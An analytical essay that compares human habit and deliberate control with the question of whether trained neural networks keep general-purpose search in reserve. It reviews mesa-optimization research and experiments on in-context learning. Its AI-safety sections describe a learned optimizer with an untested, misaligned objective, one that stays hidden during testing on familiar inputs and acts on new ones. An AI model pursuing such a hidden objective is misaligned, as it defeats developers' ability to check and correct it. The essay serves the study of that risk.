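| Result | Same regions active again | Earlier process or response intact | Takes over without relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New noun list (Raichle and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, for choosing verbs in general | Yes, but only where no practised answer exists |
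| Attention to a learned finger sequence | Yes, though less than in new learning | Unclear | Not tested |
| Reversed pairings | Yes, in the ACC | Unclear | Unclear |
| Monkeys switching colours on a cue (Hikosaka and Isoda) | Pre-SMA active at each switch | Yes, for the other colour rule | Yes, if control acts in time |
| Monkeys switching after a smaller reward | ACC active before a switch | Yes, for the other movement | Yes, once they act on the poor outcome |
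| KP switching keys (Roberts and Husain) | Not measured | Yes, for the other key | Yes, but slowly |
| Alphabet arithmetic with new letters | Not measured | Yes, at about the original time per step | Yes |
| Letter search with targets and distractors swapped | Not measured | Partly, according to participants' reports | No, full recovery took longer than first learning |

The best evidence that a displaced method stays intact comes from response times in Logan's alphabet arithmetic task. When practiced people were given new letters, each extra counting step again added about as much time as it does for beginners. This timing is more specific evidence of counting than a brain scan showing prefrontal activity would be, because many kinds of effort would produce that activity.

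But people can also count through the alphabet and choose verbs outside the experiment. They may have kept these abilities because practice leaves old methods intact, or because they had had them since childhood and occasionally used them elsewhere. The monkeys' other colour rule had even less time to fade, since they kept returning to it. We can't tell from these cases whether someone can recover a method that she learned only for one task and hasn't used since that task became automatic.

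The amount of practice also matters. Raichle's participants practised for less than 15 minutes, while Kelly and Garavan note that experiments on thinking tasks usually involve hours of practice and those on movement often continue for weeks. People who can still use a method after a short experiment may lose it after years of disuse. Researchers could test this by teaching people an unusual method for solving a problem, letting them practise until they remembered most of the answers, and bringing them back months later. New problems would show whether they still had the method, and old problems with changed answers would show whether they could use it even when they remembered the old answer.

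## Whether the return of control repairs performance

A driver who stops to think on her usual route may still fail to get where she wants to go, because her thoughts keep returning to the usual road, the habit keeps interfering with her new plan, or attending to her hands and feet makes her drive worse. Experiments on chess, visual search, flying and typing show these kinds of failure, and some also show when deliberate control helps.

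### A familiar solution that hides a better one

In 1942, the psychologist A. S. Luchins gave people problems about measuring water with jugs. One method solved the first five. It also solved the next two, but over 80 per cent of people missed a simpler method for these. Only the simpler method solved the eighth problem, which 64 per cent of people failed. In a group that had skipped the first five, only 5 per cent failed it. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, after the German word for a mental set.

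People who have solved a few jug problems are not experts, so Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, tested 34 strong chess players. The players saw a position that White could win by "smothered mate", a five-move sequence that all young players learn, or by a less familiar three-move sequence. They had unlimited time to find the shortest win and thought aloud. Those who missed the shorter win then saw the same position with one bishop moved, so that smothered mate was impossible but the three-move win still worked. A group of weaker players saw only this second version.

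| Skill level | Standard deviations above the average player | Found the shorter win when smothered mate was possible | Found it when smothered mate was impossible |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grand Master | 5.5 | 100% | Not tested |
| International Master | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Master | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Master | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | Not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | Not tested | 13% |
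| Class C | 0 | Not tested | 0% |

The experts who missed the shorter win were able to find it, since all of them did once smothered mate was impossible. With the familiar solution available, the experts did about as well as players three standard deviations weaker did without it. In an ordinary game, someone that much weaker would have almost no chance of beating them. The groups were small, and 50 per cent of the International Masters means three people. But there was a similar gap in a second experiment with four other positions. Candidate Masters found the best move 35 per cent of the time when a familiar alternative was available, compared with 47 per cent for average players when there was none.

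All the players noticed smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter solution. Those who failed to find one searched for a median of eight or nine seconds, about as long as those who succeeded. So deliberate control did return in one sense, because the players kept trying to find a better move after they had an answer.

*Why good thoughts block better ones* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) recorded the eye movements of chess Candidate Masters who said they were looking for a better solution. They kept looking at features of the solution they already had and spent little time on the squares they needed for the shorter win. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) explains that recognising a familiar situation activates a schema, which directs attention to whatever fits it. The player then finds more support for the first idea and believes this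 support came from an open-minded search.

The effect also persisted when the familiar solution was no longer possible. Players who had first tried the original position took 78 seconds to solve the altered one, compared with 37 seconds for similar players who hadn't seen the original.

A habit that seems to work gives no sign of error. Smothered mate does win the game, so a player who checks it finds nothing wrong. Bilalić and colleagues think this lack of negative feedback explains why players gave up after a few seconds. The driver who misses the turning to the pharmacy also has no sign of trouble, but she has forgotten her goal, whereas the chess players remembered theirs and still missed the better move. Twelve other strong players who saw both solutions predicted that 74 per cent of Masters would find the shorter one, when only 18 per cent had.

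Greater expertise made players less likely to miss the best move, but it's unclear whether this reflects flexibility or knowledge, because a Grand Master may have met the less familiar pattern more often. In the second experiment, International Masters and Grand Masters saw the best move immediately about half the time, compared with 9 per cent for Candidate Masters. In three of the four positions, Bilalić and colleagues could also look separately at the players who had not seen it immediately. International Masters and Grand Masters later found it in 11 of 12 cases, Masters in 13 of 24 and Candidate Masters in 11 of 32.

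Stronger players were therefore also better at finding an alternative they had first missed. This advantage could still depend on knowledge, as Bilalić and colleagues acknowledge. A move that someone has played or studied many times is more likely to come to mind during a few seconds of checking.

### A habit that keeps interfering

In other cases, people know their old response is wrong and still can't stop it from interfering. After Shiffrin and Schneider swapped the targets and distractors in a letter search, participants took more than twice as long to recover as they had taken to learn the original search. The researchers also tried the swap on people with far more practice, roughly 20,000 trials on various search tasks. Some had always looked for digits among consonants and now had to look for consonants among digits, while others made the opposite change.

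Before the swap, participants detected both targets about 80 per cent of the time when two appeared. Afterwards, with the same display time of 60 milliseconds, they detected both about 20 per cent of the time and hardly improved over 12 blocks of 132 trials. All of them had predicted that the change would make no difference, and they were startled by how hard the task became. The old habit still interfered, even though digits and letters are easy to tell apart and the new rule was simple.

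The swap could have slowed their deliberate search or directed it to the wrong characters. A comparison condition helps to separate these explanations by drawing both targets and distractors from the characters that people had previously learned to look for. Performance was about the same as before the change, so deliberate search still worked normally when every character attracted attention equally, but suffered when only the distractors did. In another experiment, a single old target in a part of the display that people were supposed to ignore made them much more likely to miss a real target elsewhere. So even after people return to deliberate search, an old habit can keep influencing what they examine.

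Pilots in an emergency may also know that something is wrong without finding the right response. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes a study in which the NASA psychologist Steve Casner and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. All 18 responded correctly when the emergencies matched those in training, but pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies arose in different circumstances.

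The pilots' success with the trained versions suggests that they knew the procedures, so they probably struggled to recognise which one to use or to stay calm enough to use it. Geven emphasises recognition, which he says people have to learn, while Williams emphasises the difficulty of staying calm and focused. The comparison can't separate the two problems, because the unfamiliar versions could have made both worse.

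Pilots handled the expected emergencies more reliably than the unfamiliar versions, but this is only limited evidence that deliberate control works well in an expected emergency. After enough drills, an emergency procedure can itself become routine, and a familiar warning may be enough to trigger it. The unfamiliar versions are a better test of whether pilots can work out what to do.

### Attention that disrupts a working skill

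Deliberate control can also worsen skilled performance that was going well. For instance, typists who have to attend to their hands type worse, apparently because they deliberately control details that the inner loop normally handles.

As Norman and Shallice suggested, deliberate control may impair a skill partly because people then do one at a time the steps that usually overlap. Suppose each keystroke in a five-letter word takes 300 milliseconds from start to finish, but a skilled typist starts a new one every 100 milliseconds. The fifth keystroke begins after 400 milliseconds, so the word takes 700. If she finishes each keystroke before starting the next, the word takes 1,500 milliseconds. Attention could therefore disrupt a skill without making the person any worse at its parts. Attending to each key would slow a beginner less, because she already types one letter at a time.

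Norman and Shallice argue that conflicts over attention mostly arise when people start actions, not while they carry them out. On this view, a typist may benefit from thinking before she starts an unusual word but gain little from supervising each keystroke of a familiar one.

Supporters of Mesh theory, which holds that skilled performers use deliberate control mainly for strategy, can accept all this. They reply that harm from attending to the mechanics of a movement doesn't show that attention in general harms experts. A golfer can judge the slope without disturbing her stroke, but if she tries to control the angle of her wrists, she interferes with the part that practice has made automatic. The distinction seems right, though it is less clear-cut when a strategic decision requires a different movement, such as when she decides to hit the ball more softly.

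Researchers also learn little about whether attention helps repair a faulty skill when they ask people to attend to one that already works. The attention impairs performance, and there is no fault for it to correct. If a key starts to stick, a typist may do better to press it deliberately and type more slowly until she has adjusted. To measure that benefit, researchers would have to compare people who attended to the sticking key with people who kept typing as usual.

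### When the return of control helps

Deliberate control is most likely to repair a performance when four conditions hold:

- The person detects the problem early enough.
- She has time to act.
- She has general knowledge that applies to the new situation.
- She attends to the part of the skill that needs to change.

These conditions depend on one another. For example, early detection gives her more time, and better general knowledge can help her detect the problem.

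Chess players did much better when the familiar move was visibly bad. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tested 17 experts and 17 novices on positions that resembled a familiar checkmate but didn't allow it. In one position, the familiar move was good but not the best, and eight people in each group chose it. In three others, where it was a blunder, none of the experts chose it and most of the novices avoided it.

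Eye movements showed a similar difference. When the familiar move was good, the players who chose it kept looking at that part of the board, while the experts who found the best move gradually looked elsewhere. When the familiar move was a blunder, both experts and novices gradually looked away. This suggests that people can escape a familiar idea before acting on it if they can see, by thinking ahead, that it will fail. However, only one position had a good familiar move, and it always came before the three with blunders, so differences between the positions or practice during the experiment could explain part of the result.

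People can also practise detection. Casner and his colleagues recommend that pilots practise emergencies in more than one form and sometimes without warning. A drill that always begins the same way teaches a pilot to carry out a procedure but gives her little practice in recognising when to use it.

Even when someone notices the problem, the habitual response may be too quick to stop. Cheyne, Ferrari and Cheyne (2012), in *Intended actions and unexpected outcomes*, showed 12 people a new digit every 1.15 seconds. Participants pressed the same button for every digit except 3, which appeared on 20 per cent of trials and required a different finger or hand. They tended to respond faster just before trials on which they failed to switch, which suggests that their usual response had become more automatic. Medial and frontal brain activity was greater after these errors than after correct responses.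 Cheyne and colleagues suggest that some of this activity may have been a signal to stop that came too late.

Some quick switches didn't need deliberate control, though. People sped up before their fastest correct switches, and activity in the right frontal lobe was weaker on these trials than on slower ones. The researchers take this as a sign that stopping the usual response had become more automatic. Under severe time pressure, a trained response to a cue may work where deliberation is too slow. A driver who can't rely on such a response can still gain time to think by slowing down before the junction.

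Time helps less if the person doesn't know how to use it. Bilalić and colleagues tested this with 12 chess players who specialised in a particular line of play. In the first of three positions, a standard plan was best. In the second, a bishop stood on a different square, which ruled the plan out. In the third, the bishop stayed on that square, but other changes made the plan good again. All 12 players solved the first two, but only four of the five Grand Masters and none of the other seven solved the third.

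Most of the players mentioned the right plan and then rejected it. The successful ones were also dissatisfied with the alternatives, so they went back to the plan and examined it more closely. They needed enough knowledge to recognise that their current answers were poor and to find a better one. The size of this advantage is uncertain because there were so few players, but the result helps explain how greater expertise can make someone more flexible even though it also gives her more habits.

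General knowledge also helped the people whose search targets and distractors had been swapped. When Shiffrin and Schneider lengthened the displays to 120 milliseconds, participants did better than they had in ordinary deliberate search at 200 milliseconds. Their results suggested that they were looking for any member of the new target category, such as any digit, instead of comparing each character with the particular targets they had memorised. This strategy saved time, but the researchers found no appreciable return of automatic detection even after 30 blocks of the reversed task.

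According to *The retention of manual flying skills in the automated cockpit* (2014), pilots who rely on automation keep their ability to scan instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well. They may lose some of the cognitive skills needed for manual flying, depending on how actively they supervise the automation. A pilot who takes over could therefore handle the controls well but have trouble with the thinking involved.

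Finally, a person who detects a problem in time and knows the skill well can still attend to the wrong part of it. If a golfer misses because she misread the slope, working on her wrists won't correct the error and may spoil a good stroke. To choose the right part to change, she has to find out why the shot failed, and she may not be able to tell from a single miss.

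## Arguments over whether a trained network would keep general-purpose optimization in reserve

The chess players who escaped a familiar idea had other knowledge to fall back on. A neural network has such knowledge only if training put it there, and training keeps whatever improves results on the training data. AI safety researchers disagree about whether this would produce a general ability to search for good options. To hold that ability in reserve, the network would also have to keep it while handling familiar inputs without it.

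In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it represents. The base optimizer is the learning algorithm that trains the network, usually a form of gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters slightly in the direction that improves its score. A trained network that runs its own search is a learned optimizer, or mesa-optimizer.

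Behaviour alone can't show whether a network is an optimizer, meaning a system that searches through options for one that meets a goal. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it was the cap's designer who searched for a way to do that. Similarly, a network may respond well because training has tuned its heuristics, which are stored rules or responses that work in particular situations without any search.

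General-purpose search takes any of a wide range of goals and returns a plan for reaching it, without having to list every possible plan. *Searching for Search*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, points out that people often start from constraints that many plans share. For example, a long trip will probably involve booking a flight and getting to the airport, whatever the exact destination. General-purpose search would be most useful on out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike those the network was trained on.

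### Why an untested objective matters

Hubinger and colleagues imagine a network that earns a reward for reaching a door in mazes where every door is red. During training, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red, the network might navigate skilfully to a red object instead of a door, because the training mazes improved its navigation but never tested which of the two objectives it had learned.

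That network could be searching in every maze. A search process held in reserve would be harder to check. If heuristics settled all but one in 10,000 training cases, the search would decide only 1,000 cases in ten million, and developers who tested the network on familiar inputs would see almost nothing but heuristics. An unfamiliar input could then trigger a capable planner with an objective that training had hardly tested.

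However, training has fewer chances to improve planning that the network rarely uses. Planning held in reserve is dangerous in this way only if the network can learn to plan well from a few cases or practices planning on other tasks.

### Why training might produce a search process

The main argument for learned search is that training can't prepare a separate response for every situation. Gradient descent can correct a heuristic only after it fails, whereas a learned optimizer can work out a response to a new situation immediately.

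Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of options still under consideration. An environment contains N situations, each of which needs a completely different response. Training supplies P bits in total and spends f(x) of them on building a search process that contributes x bits whenever the network runs. It spreads the rest over the N situations, so each one receives

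(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose training supplies 1,000 bits, and a search process that contributes 10 bits costs 500 to build. These numbers are invented.

| Number of situations | Bits per situation, heuristics only | Bits per situation, with search |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 100 | 60 |
| 50 | 20 | 20 |
| 200 | 5 | 12.5 |

Search becomes the better option once the number of situations exceeds f(x)/x, which is 50 here. This threshold doesn't depend on the amount of training, as long as there is enough to build the search process.

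Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable simplifications. One is that a heuristic learned in one situation is useless in all the others, which exaggerates the advantage of search when situations resemble each other. The model also gives all situations equal weight, while training that rewards average performance gives little weight to rare ones. This difference matters a great deal because a reserve would be useful mainly in rare situations.

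A second argument applies even without much variety. A list of every turn in a long maze takes more information than a short program that can solve any maze. Training tends to favour simpler solutions, so Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a network trained on a single maze might learn to solve mazes in general. *Searching for Search* adds that a process that breaks problems into smaller ones benefits from accepting different goals. The commuter planning a drive to work, for instance, might first find a way to a bridge and then a way from the bridge to her office. A process that can plan both parts could also plan a route to somewhere else.

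These arguments support learned search better than search held in reserve. In the maze example, the network would search on every run. *Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency*, a self-described highly speculative post, comes closer to describing a reserve. It describes a hypothetical network that learns to play platform games by heuristics such as jumping over projectiles. If jump height varies between levels, the network can learn a fixed adjustment for each height. But if jumping sometimes also fires a shot, and levels contain both enemies and fragile vases, there may be too many combinations to memorise. The network would then need an internal objective to tell which changes to its heuristics are improvements.

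For a while, such a network would contain both heuristics and an inner optimizer, and the two would often disagree. But according to the post, planning would probably prove more useful and eventually dominate, so a search process that runs only when heuristics fail would be a temporary stage of training.

*Value Formation*, by the same writer, proposes that a network's heuristics would invoke general-purpose search in unfamiliar circumstances, so the network could adapt without waiting for more training. This proposal also requires the network to use the search as soon as it appears, because training would not improve a search process that contributed nothing.

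### Why heuristics might be all there is

A few simple rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a network that plays it does not need to search. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought that many other networks could also do without search. Developers used far more computation to train a network than to run it, so it seemed efficient to do most of the optimization during training and leave the network with finely tuned heuristics. Chess and Go were exceptions, where the best programs combined learned heuristics with a search procedure that programmers had written.

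Even if a search process would help, gradient descent might not find it. Each small change generally has to improve the score, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a large part of an optimization algorithm might have to be in place before it brings any benefit.

A similar problem arises for a fully developed search process if the network stops using it. Gradient descent changes each parameter according to how a slight change would affect the score. If the search never affects the output, slight changes to it don't affect the score. Training therefore does nothing to keep the search accurate, and improvements to other abilities that use the same parameters may damage it.

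*Searching for Search* gives further reasons to doubt that transformers, the type of network behind most large language models, would learn to search. A transformer passes information through a fixed number of layers for each prediction, so it can't carry out a search that needs more steps than that. A layer also can't pass information back to itself, so a network that had to evaluate several moves in turn might have to learn the same evaluation separately in several layers. The post therefore takes seriously the possibility that transformers use "a giant bag of heuristics" and nothing we would call search.

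The limit on steps applies to a single prediction. A language model that writes out intermediate results can read them back and continue from them, so it can take many more steps before answering. Hubinger and colleagues expected this kind of stored state to favour learned optimizers. The ability to take more steps weakens the objection based on this limit, but doesn't show that the model uses them to search.

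Shard theory, a proposal about how people and AI systems acquire values, suggests an alternative. It holds that rewards build up many separate influences on behaviour, called shards, each active in certain contexts. A shard formed by past rewards of juice, for example, favours plans that lead to juice. An unfamiliar situation might activate several shards or none, and there would be no general controller to take over. Planning would still be possible, since shards compete over plans, so the theory is more of an argument against a single objective that governs the network whenever its habits fail.

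### A reserve that programmers built

The cognitive architecture Soar, mentioned earlier as a precursor of conflict monitoring, is a working example of general-purpose optimization held in reserve. According to Laird's *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022), Soar's rules propose, evaluate and carry out actions. A fixed procedure selects an action unless the rules are insufficient, in which case the program reaches an impasse.

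Suppose a Soar program is driving the commuter's route when it meets the barrier. It could reach three kinds of impasse. Its rules may propose no action, they may propose two detours without indicating which is better, or the program may have chosen the river road but have no rules for getting there.

In each case, Soar creates a substate, a separate workspace for finding the missing knowledge. There the program might plan ahead, search its memory or look for information outside, selecting and applying actions in the same way as before. Laird contrasts this with architectures that have a separate module for reasoning about their own reasoning. So Soar can return to general problem solving without a separate supervisor like Norman and Shallice's.

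Soar can also turn the solution into a routine by chunking, which *Chunking in Soar* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1985) describes as acquiring rules from goal-based experience. If the program works out that the river road is the better detour, chunking stores the result as a rule, together with the conditions that led to it. In a similar situation, the rule supplies the answer in one step and no impasse occurs. According to *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, a page of the Soar manual, chunking can compress hundreds of rule applications into one. The rules can also be quite general. An arithmetic program that learned 1,263 rules in an earlier version of Soar learned only eight in a later one.

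But an impasse signals only that knowledge is missing or in conflict. If a stored rule applies where it shouldn't and nothing opposes it, the program continues without an impasse, like the driver who misses the turning to the pharmacy. According to the manual, this could happen after a programmer marks an action as a last resort, to be used only when every other option has failed. If the action works, the rule that Soar learns from it may leave out that condition, and the program could later take the action too early. Soar can now trace the preferences behind a choice and add the missing condition, but this only improves the rule and doesn't help impasses detect errors.

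### The parts a network would need

A working reserve needs at least four things:

- A general procedure, with enough knowledge of the world to predict what its options would lead to.
- A detector that registers when the routine response is inadequate.
- A way to hand over, so that the procedure's answer replaces the routine one.
- Something that preserves the procedure while it is unused.

Soar's programmers supply the basic procedure, the detector and the handover. They also protect the procedure, because chunking adds rules to memory without changing the software that makes decisions. In a trained network, all of this has to come from training or the network's design.

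A general-purpose search procedure is of little use without knowledge of the world. *General agents need world models* notes that flexible, goal-directed behaviour in people relies heavily on mental models of the world, which they use to set goals and plan actions. A network may have a good method for comparing routes and still choose badly if its model leaves out road closures. An unfamiliar input could therefore cause the search to fail as well as the heuristics.

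A network might not need a separate detector to trigger a search. A standard transformer does about the same amount of computation whether a prediction is easy or hard, so it saves no time by leaving a search out. Search and heuristics could both run on every input, like calculation and memory in Logan's race, with the search determining the output only when the heuristics respond weakly. This arrangement would work on inputs that match no heuristic, but it would fail when an unfamiliar input resembled a familiar one closely enough to trigger a strong but wrong response. If a model writes out its reasoning, a longer search does take more computation, so detecting when one is worthwhile becomes useful.

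Preserving the search process while it goes unused is probably the hardest part. Developers often add a penalty that, at every training step, slightly shrinks parameters that don't improve the score. If the penalty removes one part in 100,000 at each step, an unused parameter keeps about 37 per cent of its value after 100,000 steps and less than 1 per cent after 500,000. A search process could survive this if it shared most of its parameters with abilities the network used often.

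Disuse can matter in designed systems too. The review *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) describes how another architecture, ACT-R, stores facts permanently, but whether and how quickly it can retrieve them depends on their activation. In such a system, a method that relied on long-unused facts could remain but come back too slowly to help.

### How far the analogy with the brain goes

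Human behavior provides little evidence about whether a trained system would keep a general procedure that it never used for anything. The commuter who drives out of habit can still work out a detour, but she also uses her ability to plan for other things. That morning she may have arranged a meeting or cooked an unfamiliar meal, tasks that probably recruit the same frontoparietal network. Everyday use may also have preserved counting through the alphabet and choosing verbs.

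People also keep learning from new situations throughout life, whereas developers usually stop changing a network's parameters once they release it. *What Environment Properties Select Agents For World-Modeling?* ranks systems by how much they adapt after training, from look-up tables to ideal agents that constantly adjust to their situation. It places people between these extremes, and advanced language models between look-up tables and people, because these models can improve at some problems by using information in their current input.

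If a reserve search process survives training, fixed parameters keep it from fading through disuse. But they also prevent anything like chunking. A person who finds a detour will remember it, and after enough trips it will become a habit. A network with fixed parameters and no external memory would have to work out the same detour every time, and its search process would never get better at it.

Human planning isn't fully separate from habit either. Morris et al. propose that people use stored estimates of value to think of a few promising options and then choose among them by planning. This saves effort, but people may miss the best choice in an unusual situation because it never occurs to them. If a network's search took its options from trained heuristics in the same way, it could be much less capable on unfamiliar inputs than the worst case assumes.

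Hubinger and colleagues also compare training with evolution, which gave plants simple fixed responses and people brains that can find good actions in entirely new environments. They don't expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny. At most, it shows that a selection process can produce a general optimizer, not that gradient descent would produce one or preserve one that was rarely used.

### When a reserve is likelier

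Both sides' arguments depend on how often the search would earn its keep during training. Let p be the share of training cases in which heuristics fail, g the average gain from using search in those cases, and c the average cost per training case of keeping it, including any capacity that heuristics could have used. Training favours keeping the search when

pg > c

For example, if search gains half a point when heuristics fail, and keeping it loses a thousandth of a point per case, it is worth keeping when heuristics fail in more than one case in 500. If they fail in one case in 10,000, training favours a network without it. The inequality gives a condition for keeping a search process but doesn't predict that one will appear, because gradient descent may not find it.

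A network is therefore most likely to keep search in reserve when heuristics handle most training cases but fail often enough to keep search useful. If heuristics failed in most cases, the network would search most of the time, and search would no longer be a reserve. The frequency of failure has to be judged over the whole of training. A network that learns only one route may lose any general method for finding its way, while a network trained on thousands of different tasks could use search on some of them and have it available for the rest.

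How often training requires the search also affects how dangerous a reserve would be. Frequent use should make the search more capable, but it also gives more chances to expose a wrong objective. Those chances help only if the unfamiliar cases distinguish the wrong objective from the intended one. For example, a network meant to find doors could practise on a thousand new mazes and still pursue red things instead, if every door in those mazes was red.

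## Evidence from trained networks on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers can test some of these arguments by training a network on a task it could do either by a general method or from memory, then giving it inputs that only the general method can handle. To hold the general method in reserve, a network must have learned it, switch to it when the input is unfamiliar, and retain it through disuse. Most experiments test only one or two of these conditions.

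### How in-context learning appears and fades

In-context learning means working out an answer from examples in the current input. In-weights learning means recalling an association that training has stored in the network's parameters. Suppose a network reads the following sequence, in which Greek letters stand for pictures of handwritten characters and numbers for their labels:

β 42, α 17, β 42, α 17, α ?

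The network can find α earlier in the sequence and copy the label that follows. If α has had the label 17 throughout training, the network can also answer from memory. Both methods give 17, so the answer doesn't show which one the network used. But if the sequence reads "β 0, α 1, α ?", only a network that uses the context will reliably answer 1.

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) used this test on transformers trained on up to 12,800 kinds of character. An earlier study with the same design had stopped after 500,000 training steps, when in-context learning was still improving. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps. In-context accuracy rose, peaked and then faded, while the networks kept getting better at the training task, so the training score alone would not have revealed the decline.

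More kinds of character or a wider network slowed the decline of in-context learning, while adding layers made no consistent difference. Making some characters moderately more common than others delayed the decline, but when a few characters dominated the data, in-context learning never appeared.

The most effective remedy was L2 regularization, which is surprising because this kind of penalty on large parameters could erase an unused search process. With a suitable penalty, in-context learning lasted throughout training. Singh and colleagues infer that it needs smaller parameters than memorising does, so the penalty favoured it. But these networks memorised little or nothing in their weights, so in-context learning was their routine method rather than a reserve.

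Memorisation also can't replace in-context learning if the network can't memorise the answers. In the main experiments of *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025), every input came with its own rule for assigning labels, for a total of about 410 million rules over the whole of training. To study how in-context learning fades, the researchers had to set up a version in which the network could memorise the answers. Large language models train on text that contains both common and rare words, so results from small networks with fixed labels may not apply to them. Singh and colleagues didn't test any large language models.

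### Why the general method gives way

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) examined the change inside a two-layer transformer. While the network is learning in context, its first layer copies information about each character onto the label that follows it. The second layer finds the label whose copied information matches the character to be labelled, and copies that label as the answer.

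When memory takes over, the first layer stops linking each label to the character before it and processes the label on its own. The second layer hardly changes, but it now picks out the label that went with the character during training. That label must still appear in the sequence, so the network's final strategy combines memory with context. The researchers saw the switch by swapping the labels, as in "α 42, β 17, α ?". Early in training the network answered 42, following the sequence, and by the end it answered 17, the label that went with α during training.

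To find out which layer caused the network to lose its in-context method, the researchers combined layers from different stages of training. Replacing the second layer of earlier versions with the final one made little difference, except in versions from the very start of training. Fixing the first layer at a given stage kept the network's behaviour as it was at that stage. So the loss came from a change in the first layer's role.

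The surviving second layer still made relearning faster. A new network struggled to learn a task that only in-context learning could solve, but it learned quickly when the researchers gave it the second layer from a finished network. In-context learning was not a ready fallback, though, because the network had to learn part of the method again. If a network had trained from the start on data that only memory could solve, its second layer helped with in-context learning only when the researchers took it from a middle stage of training. Once the memory strategy had fully formed, switching to data that allowed either method didn't make in-context learning appear.

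Singh and colleagues summarise the rivalry in a small mathematical model. In simplified form, training tries to minimise

L = (E_context + μ) × E_memory + α × overlap

E_context and E_memory are the errors of the two methods, and μ is a small disadvantage of in-context learning. The overlap term, weighted by α, penalises the network for keeping both versions of the first layer. The two methods share the parameters that represent the second layer, so progress on one can help the other.

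In the simulation, μ was 0.1. If the in-context error has fallen to 0 while the memory error is still 1, the loss is 0.1, ignoring the overlap, so training can still lower the loss by improving memory. Once the memory error reaches 0, the first term of the loss is 0 however bad the in-context method becomes, and the overlap penalty removes what remains of that method. In this model, a general method disappears because a competing method needs the same resources, a faster and more active process than decay through disuse.

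The model also implies that removing the disadvantage μ should keep in-context learning from fading. Normally the α in the context and the α in the question are different drawings, so matching them is imperfect. When the researchers made the two drawings identical, in-context learning persisted in both the two-layer network and a 12-layer one. Again, though, the general method lasted because it had become the better way to do the routine task.

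Rare inputs can also keep a general method useful. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes another two-layer transformer in which the two methods compete during training, and only in-context learning works on the rare part of the data. Training should favour keeping a general method under these conditions.

### Words the network has never seen

A character with a new label is only partly unfamiliar, because the network has seen the character before. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) tested words that carried no stored information. A reader can tell from "the gluck is wug" that "gluck" is a noun and "wug" an adjective, without having seen either word before. To create the same situation for a language model, the researchers replaced a word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network,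 with random values.

One study took saved versions of BERT, an early language model, from different stages of its training and trained a simple classifier at each stage to tell nouns from adjectives using the network's internal activity. The classifiers' accuracy on random words rose early in BERT's training and then fell to chance. The model's use of context for words it knew declined much more slowly. The random-word test is closer to a test of real novelty than the experiments with characters.

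"Active forgetting" solved this problem, though regularization didn't. In a small model, Anand and colleagues reset all the embeddings every 1,000 training steps, so the network could never rely on stored information about particular words. It learned to handle new words almost perfectly, but lost the benefit of remembering common ones. They then tried "temporary forgetting", in which the resets stop partway through training. With suitable settings, the network used memory for common words and context for rare or new ones, even when a few words dominated the data.

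Of the experiments on in-context learning, this one comes closest to producing a general method held in reserve. The method handled unfamiliar words and survived after the resets stopped, though it probably wasn't completely idle, since rare words continued to appear in the training data. The network also doesn't seem to need a separate novelty detector. The context may determine the answer when the network has little stored in memory about a word, as in Logan's race between calculation and memory.

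The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-2, a larger language model from 2019, while randomly replacing about 10 per cent of the words' embeddings. This made the model much better at simple logical arguments containing unseen words, whereas ordinary fine-tuning didn't help. They call this a proof of concept, and the experiment leaves open whether the method would work in the full training of a large model.

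### People and transformers on the same task

Ordinary practice can leave people without a general method too. In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2025) gave people and small transformers a similar task. Seven images and seven digits formed a ring around a central image. The correct answer was always the digit three steps clockwise from the ring image that matched the central one. Nobody told the participants this rule, but they could discover it or memorise which digit went with which image.

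The researchers varied how often each image appeared. The tests required the rule for new images and memory for familiar images without a match in the ring. Random guessing would be right about 10 per cent of the time.

| Training images | People's accuracy when they needed the rule | People's accuracy when they needed memory |
|---|---:|---:|
| All equally common | 85.7% | 7.3% |
| A few very common | 17.0% | 97.4% |
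| A mixture of both kinds | 65.6% | 57.4% |

Transformers showed the same trade-off between the rule and memory. With the mixture, 62 per cent of the networks and 34 per cent of the people learned to use both.

People who had memorised a few images did as well during training as those who had found the rule. They could presumably reason about many other things, yet they didn't find the rule when they saw new images. Without feedback, they had no way to check a guess. So someone who can reason in general may not have a method for a particular task, and may not work one out when memorised answers no longer apply.

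People and transformers responded differently to training with varied images first and repetitive ones later. This order tests whether learners keep a rule once they can answer from memory. Transformers learned the rule and then lost it. People trained in this order did better on new images than people trained in the reverse order, with no loss of memory for familiar ones. They also followed the rule more often when it conflicted with a remembered answer. This is some of the best evidence that people keep a general method better than these networks do, although the human experiment was short and doesn't show whether the rule would last through months of routine practice.

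Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, compare in-context learning to human working memory, and in-context and in-weight learning to controlled and automatic processing, respectively. They first trained a network on many related tasks so that it learned to pick up a new task from examples. They then gave it new tasks while letting its parameters change.

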